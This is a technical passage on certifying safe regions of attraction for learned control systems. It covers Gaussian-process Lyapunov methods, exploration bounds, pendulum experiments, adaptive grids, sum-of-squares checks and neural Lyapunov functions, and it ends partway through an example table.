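In the one-dimensional example, suppose the initial safe set runs from −0.4 to 0.4, the grid points for states and actions are 0.002 apart, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At $x = 0.4$, the action −0.4 lowers $v$ from 0.16 to 0.04, a drop of 0.12. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ and the Lipschitz margin of 0.006 leaves 0.064. Since $L_{\Delta v} = 6$, the same action passes at states up to about 0.0107 farther out, which includes the grid point 0.41. The level set then reaches 0.41, so $c$ is about 0.168. The pair $(0.41, -0.4)$ is safe to try because $0.04 + 0.05 + 2\times0.01 = 0.11$ is less than $c$. The next round starts from this larger set, and after enough rounds the oracle reaches the ends of the interval.

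With grid points 0.02 apart, the oracle never gets beyond 0.4, even with perfect knowledge. The best action at $x = 0.4$ takes the machine straight to the target and lowers $v$ by 0.16. Subtracting the margin of 0.06 leaves 0.10, which is enough to cover a distance of about 0.017, but the next grid point is 0.02 away. To move outward by one grid point in this example, the oracle needs a drop in $v$ of more than $\varepsilon + 3L_{\Delta v}\tau$, the error plus three times the usual margin.

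The practical loop certified the whole interval with the same grid and initial safe set because it tests the Gaussian process's bound directly at each grid point, even where it has no data nearby. The idealised learner must instead use a Lipschitz constant to extend every conclusion from a pair in its current safe set. The upper limit $\overline R_0(S_0)$ therefore applies to the idealised learner but not to every safe method.

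Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the algorithm explores the largest possible region, meaning the largest relative to this oracle. That region depends on $v$, the grid, the Lipschitz constants, the class of policies, $\varepsilon$ and the initial safe set. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that dependence on the initial safe set is a limitation of the same kind of baseline in safe Bayesian optimization, where a learner tunes parameters by trial under safety constraints.

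*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines another baseline, which does not use the Lipschitz extension. A set counts as reachable if the Gaussian process would classify it as safe once the uncertainty inside the known safe set had fallen far enough. This is closer to how the practical loop generalises, but nobody has shown that the loop matches such a baseline for regions of attraction.

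### Why the learner catches up

The idealised learner performs the oracle's three operations with its own upper bound $u_n(z)$ in place of $v(f(z)) + \varepsilon$. Each round, it measures at the pair in $S_n$ with the widest confidence interval.

If the safe set stays the same for enough rounds, repeated measurements narrow every interval in it to a width of at most $\varepsilon$. Since the true value lies in the interval, $u_n(z)$ is then at most $v(f(z)) + \varepsilon$ for every pair $z$ in the set, so the learner would add any pair that the oracle could add to the same set. Since the set has stayed the same, there is no such pair. The set contains $S_0$, so it also contains everything the oracle can reach from $S_0$.

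The set can't grow forever either. The intersected intervals never widen, so the set never loses a pair, and each growth adds at least one. The true value of $v$ never exceeds $u_n$, so an oracle with perfect accuracy would accept every pair the learner accepts. The number of growths is therefore at most the number of pairs in $\overline R_0(S_0)$, which is finite because the grid is finite. This pattern of proof comes from safe Bayesian optimization, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses it for tuning robots.

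### How many measurements it takes

The bound on $n^*$ follows from the limit $\gamma_n$ on how much information $n$ rounds can provide. Take a system with one state coordinate and a kernel with $k(z,z) \le 1$. A measurement at $z$ provides $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma_{n-1}^2(z)/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$ nats. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\sigma_{n-1}^2(z) \le \frac{\ln\bigl(1+\sigma_{n-1}^2(z)/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(1+1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\bigr)}.$$

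Summing over $N$ measurements bounds the total of the $\sigma^2$ by $2\gamma_N/\ln(1+1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$. The interval for $v$ is at most $2L_v\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}$ wide, so the squared widths at the measured pairs add up to at most

$$C\,L_v^2\,\beta_N^2\,\gamma_N, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)}.$$

The bound gains a factor of $q$ when the state has $q$ coordinates, because the $\sigma$ in the width is then a sum of $q$ standard deviations.

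While the safe set stays the same, the widest interval can only shrink, so the last width is the smallest and its square is at most the average. It is below $\varepsilon^2$ once $N/(\beta_N^2\gamma_N)$ reaches $CqL_v^2/\varepsilon^2$. Allowing that many measurements for each growth, and once more for the final check, gives

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{C\,q\,L_v^2\,\bigl(|\overline R_0(S_0)|+1\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

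The printed theorem has $L_v^2$ in the denominator, but the derivation in the paper's appendix has it in the numerator. Berkenkamp's 2019 thesis repeats both versions. A change of units shows that the numerator is right. Doubling $v$ everywhere doubles both $L_v$ and the equivalent tolerance $\varepsilon$. The experiments are the same, so the required number of measurements must not change. The ratio $L_v^2/\varepsilon^2$ stays the same, but $1/(L_v^2\varepsilon^2)$ becomes 16 times smaller.

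For a pendulum, 46 values each for angle, speed and torque give about $10^5$ pairs. With $q = 2$, $L_v = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 0.1$, the constant $C$ is about 1.73, and

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{1.73\times2\times4\times10^5}{0.01} \approx 1.4\times10^8.$$

The printed formula would give about $8.7\times10^6$. Even with $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 20$, which are far too low for so many measurements, $n^*$ would be about 25 billion. At one measurement per second, that would take almost 800 years.

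There may also be no such $n^*$, because the left-hand side has to keep growing with $n$ and might not. Berkenkamp and colleagues note only that $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$ for common kernels. Since $\beta_n^2$ grows in proportion to $\gamma_n$, the product $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows like $\gamma_n^2$, so the left-hand side keeps growing only if $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition, because its $\gamma_n$ grows like a power of $\ln n$.

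The number is enormous mostly because of the factor $10^5$. The proof assumes that the set grows by one pair at a time and that the learner has to reduce the uncertainty all over again after each addition. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, avoid this factor for a related problem, in which the dynamics are known and the learner has to discover where the obstacles are. They count only measurements taken where the interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. Each one adds at least $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum of squared widths, and the bound on that sum holds even if the safe set grows in the meantime.

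The same counting argument would work for the Lyapunov method if the learner recomputed its sets without taking a measurement whenever all intervals were narrower than $\varepsilon$. In the pendulum example, the right-hand side would fall from $1.4\times10^8$ to about 1,400. With the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, this would give about 250,000 measurements, or three days at one per second.

### The fixed-policy version

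The 2016 paper contains a simpler theorem of this kind. For a fixed policy, the oracle of Berkenkamp and colleagues extends the condition on $\dot v$ to nearby grid states, then takes the largest level set in which all grid states satisfy the condition. It needs no third operation for other actions, because the learner only measures how the machine moves under its policy. After $n^*$ measurements, the certified region contains the oracle's level set for accuracy $\varepsilon$ and lies inside the oracle's level set for perfect accuracy.

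The bound on $n^*$ has the same form, but it counts grid states instead of state-action pairs. On the pendulum grid with 46 values per axis, the count is 46 times smaller. The older confidence band more than cancels this advantage, because its squared multiplier was about two million in the earlier example, compared with nine for the 2017 formula.

The 2016 bound also mistakenly contains the symbol for the Lipschitz constant of the derivative of $v$, where the proof uses $L_v$, the largest slope of $v$.

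### States the learner can't reach

Both theorems assume that the learner can bring the machine safely to any state it selects to measure. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which is false for a pendulum. At the state with the largest angle in a certified region, the pendulum must be moving inward, since otherwise it would leave the region or fail to lower $v$. A moment earlier, it was therefore leaning farther, outside the region. No controller can bring the pendulum to this state from inside the region, however strong the motor, so someone would have to place it there by hand.

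The widest interval may be at a state that the learner can't reach, in which case it keeps choosing a measurement that it can't make. Choosing only among reachable states avoids this, but then the intervals elsewhere in the region aren't guaranteed to become narrow. The Gaussian process may still predict well there from nearby data.

A baseline that accounts for reachability is a fairer comparison. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses one for systems with finitely many states, where the oracle may add a state only if it can get there and back safely. Prajapat and colleagues do the same for continuous systems. Their learner plans a path that starts in a known safe set, passes through a point where the uncertainty is at least $\varepsilon$, and returns to the safe set within a time $T$. The rule is much easier to follow because the learner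 needn't visit the most uncertain point.

Even so, some systems don't allow full exploration. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only counter-clockwise towards an obstacle at an unknown position. It has to come close to find the obstacle, but by then it can't turn back. Their theorem excludes such systems by assumption and covers those that a controller can steer in any direction locally, such as cars and drones.

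For unknown dynamics, Berkenkamp proposes a planner that looks several steps ahead. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that returns the machine to the safe region for every model error within the confidence band. If it finds none, it carries out the rest of its previous plan and then switches to the safe policy. In pendulum simulations without resets, four-step plans gathered the most information over 200 steps. Five-step plans did slightly worse because the predicted uncertainty grows with each step. Berkenkamp proves that this planner is safe, but not that it explores everything the oracle would.

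### Exact policies, a fixed $v$ and no disturbances

The learner must also find the best policy in each round, as the oracle does. If it finds a worse one, its level set can be smaller than the oracle's even when all its intervals are narrow. The level set can also shrink from one round to the next. In that case, the argument that the safe set never loses a pair fails, and so does the limit on how many times the set can grow.

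Changing $v$ invalidates the same argument, because a pair that was safe under the old function may be unsafe under the new one. Keeping $v$ fixed avoids this, but then exploration can find at most the largest region that is a level set of $v$.

The theorem also requires deterministic dynamics and full knowledge of the state. Suppose a random disturbance of up to 0.05 acts on the one-dimensional system, and the certified region ends at 0.6. An action that should take the system to 0.58 may take it to 0.63, outside the region. More measurements would give a more precise estimate of the average motion, but they wouldn't prevent this. If the learner can measure the pendulum's angle but not its speed, it doesn't know which state-action pair it is about to try.

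*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* does not assume that the dynamics are deterministic. Its method learns, for each control rule, the probability that the machine is in a safe state at each time and the probability that it ends where someone can reset it. It tries only rules for which both probabilities are high enough, and stops when the uncertainty about all such rules is small. The method needs the resets because it estimates the probabilities from several independent runs of each rule. The safety guarantee is also weaker. Even if the machine is in a safe state with probability 95 percent at each moment, more than 5 percent of runs may leave the safe states at some point.

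### Which guarantees the practical loop keeps

Berkenkamp and colleagues state that their practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantees but not the exploration guarantees. Safety does not depend on having the best policy or a fixed $v$, because each new policy must still pass the grid test. It does depend on a confidence band that contains the true dynamics, correct Lipschitz constants, a valid initial safe set and deterministic dynamics.

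The exploration proof no longer applies because the practical loop improves the policy by gradient descent, recomputes $v$, and tries only actions close to those of the current policy. It also uses the Gaussian process's bounds directly instead of extending them with Lipschitz constants. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), a similar shortcut in safe Bayesian optimization also loses the exploration guarantees. The practical loop may still certify more than the idealised learner, as it does in the one-dimensional example with the coarse grid. But if its region stops growing, the user can't tell from the theorem whether the machine has reached a real limit or the learner has chosen a poor policy, a poor $v$ or uninformative measurements.

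## How much smaller the certified region is than the true one

A certified region can be correct and still leave out most of the states from which the machine would return. In 2016 and 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their methods on simulated pendulums. Because they knew the simulated dynamics, they could compare the certified region with the true one. Each paper shows a single learning run and gives the sizes of the regions only in figures. The published code for the 2016 experiment includes enough settings to work out some of the numbers behind the figure.

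### The 2016 pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.05 newton-metre-seconds per radian. The motor's maximum torque is about 0.37 newton-metres, and the pendulum cannot recover from beyond 30 degrees. The prior model is linear, omits friction and uses a mass that is 0.05 kg too low. A linear quadratic regulator designed on this model provides both the fixed policy and the quadratic $v$.

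The code measures angles in units of 30 degrees and speeds in units of about 254 degrees per second. In these units, the grid runs from −0.5 to 0.5 on each axis with a spacing of $\tau = 0.002$. It has about 250,000 points and covers leans of up to 15 degrees. In two dimensions, a state within the grid can be as far as $\tau$ from the nearest grid point in the 1-norm. The margin $L\tau$ is therefore no larger than necessary, although it is twice what a one-dimensional system needs.

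Starting from the initial safe set, the learner took 100 measurements. The Gaussian process allowed for noise with a standard deviation of about 13 degrees per second squared, but the simulation returned exact accelerations. Like the 2017 script, the simulation placed the pendulum directly in each chosen state.

After the 100 measurements, the certified region lay inside the true one, while the region computed from the prior model extended beyond it. The "true" region in this comparison is the largest level set on which $v$ falls under the true dynamics. With the settings in the code, the regions have roughly these sizes:

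| Region | Greatest lean | Greatest speed | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set | 5° | 10°/s | 0.05 |
| Largest level set where $v$ falls, true dynamics | 13.2° | 126°/s | 1 |
| The same, with the Lipschitz margin | 12.8° | 122°/s | 0.94 |
| Largest level set where $v$ falls, prior model | 17.0° | 162°/s | 1.7 |

The learner therefore had room to enlarge its region about twentyfold. No matter how much data it collects, it can't certify a region larger than the one in the third row without a finer grid or a smaller Lipschitz constant.

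Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the prior model's region includes unsafe states. The region is invalid as a certificate because $v$ rises at some of its states, but a rise in $v$ doesn't mean that the pendulum falls. For example, a pendulum that passes the upright position at 120 degrees per second is inside the prior model's region and outside the true level set. With the code's settings, the regulator stops it at a lean of about 14 degrees, from which the motor can still push it back. The experiment shows that a certificate based on the wrong model can be false, but not that this one would have led to a fall.

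### The 2017 pendulum

The 2017 experiment also changes the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues again used a linear prior model with too little mass and no friction, but in discrete time. According to the code, the masses and the length are the same as in 2016, but the real pendulum has twice as much friction. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the learner uses the network's weights to compute a cautious upper bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant.

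The initial policy was optimal for the prior model but pushed too weakly for the real pendulum, so it performed poorly and stabilized the pendulum only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the new policy performed much better and had a larger certified region, which lay inside its true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

The data grew and the policy improved at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how much of the region's growth came from each. Certifying the old policy with the same 50 measurements would have separated the two effects. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the learner reaches the largest safe set after 30 measurements, but with a single state coordinate every connected level set is an interval, so its shape can hardly be wrong.

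### Where the experiments depart from the theory

Both experiments fix the confidence multiplier at 2, which gives up the joint guarantee and leaves only one for each state separately.

The difference is large on a fine grid. If the true dynamics were a draw from the Gaussian process, the true $\dot v$ at any one state would exceed its upper bound with a probability of about 2.3 percent. In the 2016 experiment, the largest safe level set contains roughly 130,000 grid points, so on average about 3,000 of them would have a true value above the bound. These errors would cluster because neighbouring values are strongly correlated, so some runs would have none and others a whole patch. Most errors would be harmless, since a value slightly above its bound matters only where the bound is close to failing the test. But the method does not limit the chance that at least one harmful error occurs, and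 the learner repeats the test after every measurement.

The experiments also replace global Lipschitz constants of $v$ with local ones. The guarantee still holds if each constant bounds the slope of $v$ over the whole grid cell and over all the next states that the learner can't rule out. The 2016 code instead uses the slope at the grid point. For $v = x^2$ and a cell from 0.04 to 0.06, the slope is 0.10 at the grid point but 0.12 at the outer edge. The error is small on a fine grid, but it makes the constant too small, which can invalidate the guarantee.

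In the 2016 paper, the Lipschitz constant of the unknown error $g$ holds only with some probability. The theory derives it from the norm bound $B_g$, but the code derives it from the kernel's variance and length scale. The code's value is only slightly more than one standard deviation of the slope that the kernel predicts, so under the model, before any measurements, the slope at a given state has at least a one-in-four chance of being steeper. This further weakens the joint guarantee. It did no harm in the simulation because the real pendulum's acceleration responds less steeply to the state than the prior model's does, so the total Lipschitz constant was still large enough.

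The last departure, testing the Gaussian process's bound directly at every grid point, costs the exploration guarantee but takes nothing away from safety.

### Four sources of lost region

Four things make the certified region smaller than the true one. Three of them use up part of the drop in $v$ at a grid point. The one-dimensional example $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5u_t$ shows how much. At $x = 0.4$, the policy $u = -x$ moves the state to 0.2, and $v = x^2$ falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a drop of 0.12. We assume that $\beta\sigma = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.01$.

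The next state may then be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22, so $v$ may be as high as 0.0484. Model uncertainty therefore requires subtracting only 0.0084, but the test uses the global constant $L_v = 2$ and subtracts $L_v\beta\sigma = 0.04$, which is 0.0316 more. It also subtracts the Lipschitz margin of 0.06, leaving 0.02 of the original 0.12. Slightly closer to the target, nothing would remain.

The fourth source is the mismatch in shape between the level sets of $v$ and the true region. One failing state excludes every other state with the same or a higher $v$, including those from which the machine would return. This mismatch doesn't use up any of the drop in $v$ at individual states.

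| Source of loss | Cost at $x = 0.4$ | More data | Finer grid | New $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 0.0084 | removes it | no effect | may reduce it |
| Conversion through $L_v$ | 0.0316 | removes it | no effect | may reduce it |
| Lipschitz margin | 0.06 | hardly any effect | removes it | may reduce it |
| Shape mismatch | none | no effect | no effect | can remove it |

A new $v$ helps with the first three only if its shape differs from the old one's, because doubling $v$ everywhere doubles all the penalties along with the drop.

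In the 2016 pendulum example, the margin removes only about 6 percent of the area with the code's settings and an exact model, although Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the conservative estimate to it and recommend a smaller $\tau$. Even a smaller margin would be enough, because the code's Lipschitz constant is about 3.9 at the state that limits the region, while $\dot v$ changes there by at most about 0.7 per unit of distance. Any further gap in the figure must come from model uncertainty that remains after 100 measurements.

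Shape mismatch accounts for far more of the gap. The motor can push a resting pendulum back from any lean short of 30 degrees, but the largest usable ellipse ends at about 13 degrees. The state that limits the ellipse is a lean of only about 4 degrees with an outward speed of about 65 degrees per second. Beyond that speed, the quadratic function $v$ starts to rise, although the pendulum would stop at about 9 degrees and come back. No measurement can change this, because the model already predicts the pendulum's motion correctly. The ellipse is small because $v$ gives too little weight to some states and too much to others.

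The certified share of the true region can shrink as the number of state coordinates grows. If the true region is a square and the level sets of $v$ are circles, the largest circle that fits covers 79 percent of the square. The largest ball in a four-dimensional cube covers 31 percent of it, and in six dimensions the share is 8 percent. The remedy is to learn a $v$ whose level sets fit the true region, which is a separate problem from making the check itself more accurate.

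### Finer cells only where the test fails

A uniform grid uses smaller cells than it needs far from the target, where $v$ falls by much more than the margin. *GP3* (Lederer, Kessler and Hirche, 2020) describes the adaptive grids of Bobiti and Lazar, in which the verifier splits each cell that fails the test into $2^d$ cells of half the width, where $d$ is the number of state coordinates. It then tests the new cells and continues until they pass or reach a minimum size.

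In the one-dimensional example with an exact model, suppose the initial safe set covers the states within 0.1 of the target. A uniform grid needs 720 cells of width 0.0025 to cover the rest of the interval. An adaptive grid can start with 90 cells of width 0.02. Of these, 72 pass immediately, and the verifier splits the other 18. After three rounds of splitting, every cell has passed. The final grid has 144 cells, and the verifier has run 198 tests.

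The advantage of an adaptive grid over a uniform one grows with the number of coordinates, $d$. Halving the radius of the initial safe set multiplies the size of a uniform grid by about $4^d$, but that of an adaptive grid by only about $2^d$. An adaptive grid therefore reduces the computation needed when the initial safe set is small, but learning still requires a safe initial policy, a requirement that Kushwaha and Biron criticise in their 2025 review.

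The code for the 2017 paper includes an adaptive version for a pendulum with a fixed policy. It starts with 501 points per axis (about 250,000 in total), while the uniform version uses 3,001 (about nine million). At each point that fails, the program computes how many times finer the grid would have to be there. It allows up to 16 subdivisions per axis, and raising this limit lets it certify larger regions but requires more computation.

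Splitting cells helps only where the check failed because of the margin. If $v$ doesn't fall at a state, or the model is too uncertain to show that it does, the smaller cells around that state also fail, and the time spent checking them is wasted. An adaptive grid also saves less when $v$ falls only slightly over much of the region, and if $v$ falls only slightly everywhere, the grid ends up almost as fine as the uniform one.

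### Local Lipschitz constants by interval analysis

Smaller Lipschitz constants reduce the margin without adding cells. In the example at $x = 0.4$, the slope of $v$ over the cell and the possible next states is at most 0.82, well below the global value of 2. With local bounds, the model uncertainty, converted to a change in $v$, subtracts about 0.009 from the drop instead of 0.04, and the margin falls from 0.06 to about 0.018, so about 0.09 of the drop remains instead of 0.02. If the model is exact, the same 100 grid points can certify the interval down to about 0.07 from the target, instead of 0.28 with the global constants.

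For $x^2$, the steepest slope over a cell is easy to find. For a function that a Gaussian process has learned, it isn't, because the mean prediction is a sum with one term for each measurement:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,k(x_i, x).$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ come from the measured values and may be positive or negative. Interval analysis computes with ranges instead of single numbers, so it can bound each term's slope over a whole cell. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, $k(x_i,x)$ gets steeper as $x$ moves away from $x_i$, up to a distance of one length scale, and then flattens. The largest and smallest slopes over a cell are therefore at its ends or at a point one length scale from $x_i$. Lederer and colleagues derive such bounds for squared exponential and Matérn kernels in any number of dimensions. They multiply each bound by its weight, taking the upper or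 lower end according to the sign of $\lambda_i$, and add the results.

The test used a function of two variables, 100 samples and three kernels. A simple global formula gave Lipschitz constants between about 246 and 344, and the interval method brought them below 20 with fewer than 2,000 cells. A grid with the same margin could then use cells at least 12 times as wide, so in two dimensions it would need about 150 times fewer cells. These bounds were still loose, since the sampled function's steepest slope is only about 1.03. With around a million cells, the bounds had almost stopped improving.

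Each cell's bound can be computed independently of the others, which suits graphics processors. For large numbers of cells, Lederer and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 30 over a parallel program with 64 threads on ordinary processors. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. With ten cells per axis, a 30-fold speed-up allows only about one and a half more coordinates in the same computing time.

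Lederer and colleagues also estimated the region of attraction of a generator connected to a large power grid. The dynamics are known in this example, and the Gaussian process represents $v$. For each of 1,024 starting states, they simulated ten seconds of motion and summed the squared distances from the target, then fitted the Gaussian process to these sums. Like an undiscounted total cost, the sum is a natural Lyapunov candidate. The certified region was smaller than the one they estimated by simulating 4,000 trajectories. The certified level set touches the edge of the area where $v$ decreases, so the verification step did not cause the gap. They attribute it to the imprecise fit of $v$ and expect more simulated data to help.

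The method analyses only the mean prediction. This is enough in the power example, where the mean prediction is the Lyapunov candidate and any function may serve as one. If the Gaussian process models the dynamics instead, the learner also has to account for its uncertainty, for instance by adding the usual $L_v\beta\sigma$ at each grid point. The method also does not certify the area immediately around the target, so Lederer and colleagues assume that the generator is stable within 0.1 of the target.

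### Sum-of-squares programs

If $v$ and the dynamics are polynomials, a computer can check the decrease condition without a grid. A sum-of-squares program tries to write the condition as a sum of squared polynomials, such as $(x-y)^2 + x^4$, which can never be negative. Every polynomial $p$ of degree $2k$ equals $z^\top Q z$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$, where $z$ lists all products of the variables up to degree $k$. $p$ is a sum of squares exactly when some such $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues, and finding one is a convex problem with reliable solvers.

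Tedrake's system $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$ with $v = \tfrac12x^2$ is simple enough to do by hand. The condition has to hold only where $v \le c$, so one subtracts a non-negative multiple of $c - v$ from $-\dot v$ and asks whether the rest is still a sum of squares. With the multiplier $2\alpha x^2$,

$$-\dot v - 2\alpha x^2\,(c - v) = (1 - 2\alpha c)\,x^2.$$

For $c < 1/(2\alpha)$, the right-hand side is positive everywhere except at the target. Inside $V(c)$, $-\dot v$ is at least as large, so $v$ decreases. For $\alpha = 1$, this certifies every interval that ends short of ±1, and together these intervals cover the whole true region. There is no margin and no hole around the target, because an algebraic identity holds at all states at once.

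Model uncertainty still has to enter the condition. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) uses kernels that are themselves polynomials, so the predicted mean and variance of $\dot v$ are polynomials too. Write $m$ for this mean and $w$ for this variance. The upper bound $m + \beta\sqrt w$ contains a square root, but it is negative exactly when

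$$m < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m^2 > \beta^2 w,$$

and both conditions are polynomial.

The method restricts which functions can be used, which rules out squared exponential and Matérn kernels. A polynomial kernel of low degree may be unable to represent the real error in the dynamics, in which case the confidence band is not guaranteed to hold. The pendulum's sine is not a problem, since $\theta - \theta^3/6$ is accurate to within 0.0004 up to 30 degrees and the program can allow for the remaining error. A torque limit is harder to handle because the policy then follows different formulas in different parts of the state space, and each part needs its own certificate. A neural-network policy with 64 switching units, like the one from 2017, can have a very large number of such parts.

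The matrices also grow with the number of state coordinates. For polynomials of degree eight, $Q$ has 15 rows with two coordinates, 70 with four and 1,820 with twelve. They grow much more slowly than a grid, but solvers become slow with matrices this large. The program can also fail when the condition is true, because some non-negative polynomials aren't sums of squares. This makes the certified region smaller, but it never makes the region unsafe.

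### Certification by extreme values

Random sampling avoids both the grid and the restriction to polynomials. If $N$ random states from a level set all satisfy the decrease condition, then with 95 percent confidence at most about $3/N$ of the level set violates it. For 3,000 samples, that is 0.1 percent. In the 2016 pendulum's largest safe level set, a violating patch could still cover about 130 grid cells, and Lyapunov's theorem doesn't apply if $v$ rises on even a small patch.

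*SCORE* (2026) uses extreme-value statistics, which can address the worst state instead of the typical one. It considers the largest one-step change in $v$ over the part of the level set outside the initial safe set. If this maximum is negative, $v$ falls everywhere in that region. The largest value in a random sample never exceeds the true maximum, so using it alone is too optimistic. According to extreme-value theory, if a quantity has a finite maximum, the largest values from repeated samples typically follow a distribution with an upper end point. One can estimate this end point from the samples, together with a confidence limit. The level set passes if the limit is below zero.

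Such a test needs no Lipschitz constants, so it avoids a margin based on the steepest slope anywhere. It can also treat the dynamics as a black box. With a learned model, one can apply it to $u_n(x,\pi(x)) - v(x)$, so that the confidence band still covers the model error. A 5 percent risk that the band is wrong and a 5 percent risk from sampling then give a total risk of up to 10 percent.

The drawback is that the learner no longer has a proof that covers every state. The estimate extrapolates from the highest values in the sample, so it can be wrong if a narrow peak lies between the sampled states. Without a Lipschitz constant, only the assumed shape of the distribution rules out such a peak.

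Near a smooth peak in a $d$-dimensional state space, the share of states whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Bringing the largest sampled value 100 times closer to the true maximum therefore takes about $10^d$ times as many samples. This is a factor of 100 for a pendulum, 10,000 for a pendulum on a cart and a trillion for a system with twelve state coordinates. With a fixed number of samples, the certificate for a larger system depends more on extrapolation and less on the states the samples cover.

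## Fitting the Lyapunov function to a fixed policy

In the 2016 pendulum experiment, the mismatch in shape between the level sets of $v$ and the region of attraction left far more of the region uncertified than the Lipschitz margin did. Certifying the part lost to this mismatch requires a $v$ whose level sets have a different shape.

Suppose a level set $V(c)$ lies inside the true region of attraction. As $c$ increases, the level set can grow only until it touches the region's boundary, which happens first where $v$ is lowest along that boundary. A gap remains wherever $v$ is higher on the boundary. A level set can therefore fill the region only if $v$ is constant along the whole boundary. The level sets of a quadratic $v$ are elliptical, so they can fill only an elliptical region.

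In the earlier example of a square region, the largest circular level set covers 79 percent of the area. With $v = x_1^6 + x_2^6$, this rises to 96 percent. But $v$ must also decrease at every step, so matching the region's shape is not enough. Richards and colleagues train a neural network to meet both requirements.

### A network that is zero only at the target

Their candidate is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x),$$

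where $\phi$ is a neural network with several outputs. This is the sum of the squared outputs, so it can't be negative. Sum-of-squares candidates have the same form, except that $\phi$ then consists of fixed combinations of products such as $x_1^2x_2$. The user chooses these products in advance, while a network learns its own features.

An ordinary network could output zero at some state other than the target, and $v$ would then be zero there too. Richards and colleagues rule this out through the structure of the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and applies an activation function to every entry, without adding a constant. The activation function must be zero only at zero, as tanh is. The weight matrix has the form

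$$W = \begin{bmatrix} G_1^\top G_1 + \varepsilon I \\ G_2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0,$$

and training can change $G_1$ and $G_2$ freely. For any input $z$ other than zero,

$$z^\top(G_1^\top G_1 + \varepsilon I)z = \|G_1z\|^2 + \varepsilon\|z\|^2 > 0,$$

so the upper block never turns a nonzero input into zero. Every layer passes zero on as zero and anything else as something other than zero. The same is then true of the whole network, and $v$ is positive everywhere except at the target, whatever the values of $G_1$ and $G_2$.

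With this structure, no layer can be narrower than the one before it, and $W$ has to be symmetric between two layers of equal width. Richards and colleagues cite the usual theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but it doesn't cover networks with these restrictions. Using tanh also forces every level set to be symmetric about the target. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and the layers add no constants, $\phi(-x) = -\phi(x)$, and so $v(-x) = v(x)$. This is fine for a pendulum that behaves the same on both sides, but symmetric level sets would again leave part of a lopsided region uncovered. A leaky ReLU, which Richards and colleagues also allow, avoids this symmetry because it has different slopes for positive and negative inputs.

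### Region estimation as classification

Multiplying $v$ by a constant doesn't change the shapes of its level sets, so Richards and colleagues fix the level at 1 and train the network until $V(1)$ matches the true region. This turns the task into classification. Each sampled state has a label $y$, which is +1 if it is in the true region and −1 if it isn't. The network classifies a state as safe if $v(x) < 1$.

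The training loss is

$$\sum_x \Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\,-y\,(1 - v(x))\bigr) + \lambda\,\frac{y+1}{2}\,\max\bigl(0,\,v(f(x,\pi(x))) - v(x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term penalises misclassified states in proportion to how far $v$ is from 1. A safe state with $v = 1.3$ adds 0.3 to the loss, and an unsafe one with $v = 0.8$ adds 0.2. Many classifiers are also trained with a margin between the two classes, but Richards and colleagues leave it out because safe and unsafe states can be arbitrarily close together at the edge of the region.

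The second term penalizes safe states at which $v$ rises. The factor $(y+1)/2$ is 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones, so unsafe states incur no penalty. In the experiment, $\lambda$ is 1000 and the penalty is also divided by $v(x)$, which gives states near the target more weight. If $v = 0.5$ at a safe state and rises by 0.002 in one step, the penalty is $1000 \times 0.002/0.5 = 4$, far more than the loss from a typical misclassification.

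A low loss doesn't certify a region of attraction, because the sum covers only sampled states and the penalty doesn't rule out violations. Richards and colleagues therefore run the grid test, with its Lipschitz margin, on the new $v$ after each round of training. The margin also limits how steep $v$ can be, since a steeper $v$ needs a larger margin or a finer grid.

### Growing the certified set

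The labels are the missing piece, because a learner that knew the true region wouldn't need a certificate. Richards and colleagues start from the largest level set $V(c_0)$ that passes the grid test with the untrained network, and repeat four steps:

1. Sample states from a larger level set $V(ac_k)$, where $a > 1$.
2. Simulate each state for $T$ steps under the policy. Label it safe if it starts or ends in $V(c_k)$, and unsafe otherwise.
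3. Train the network on these labels.
4. Run the grid test on the new $v$ to find the next certified level $c_{k+1}$.

If the simulation is accurate, a safe label is always correct, because a state that enters a region of attraction goes on to the target. An unsafe label may be wrong, because the state may need more time to enter the region.

Take Tedrake's system $\dot x = -x + x^3$, whose true region runs from −1 to 1, and suppose that the learner has certified the states up to 0.6 with $v = x^2$. With $a = 3$, it samples states up to about 1.04. A simulation of two seconds gives these labels:

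| Starting state | Time to reach 0.6 | Label | Does the state return? |
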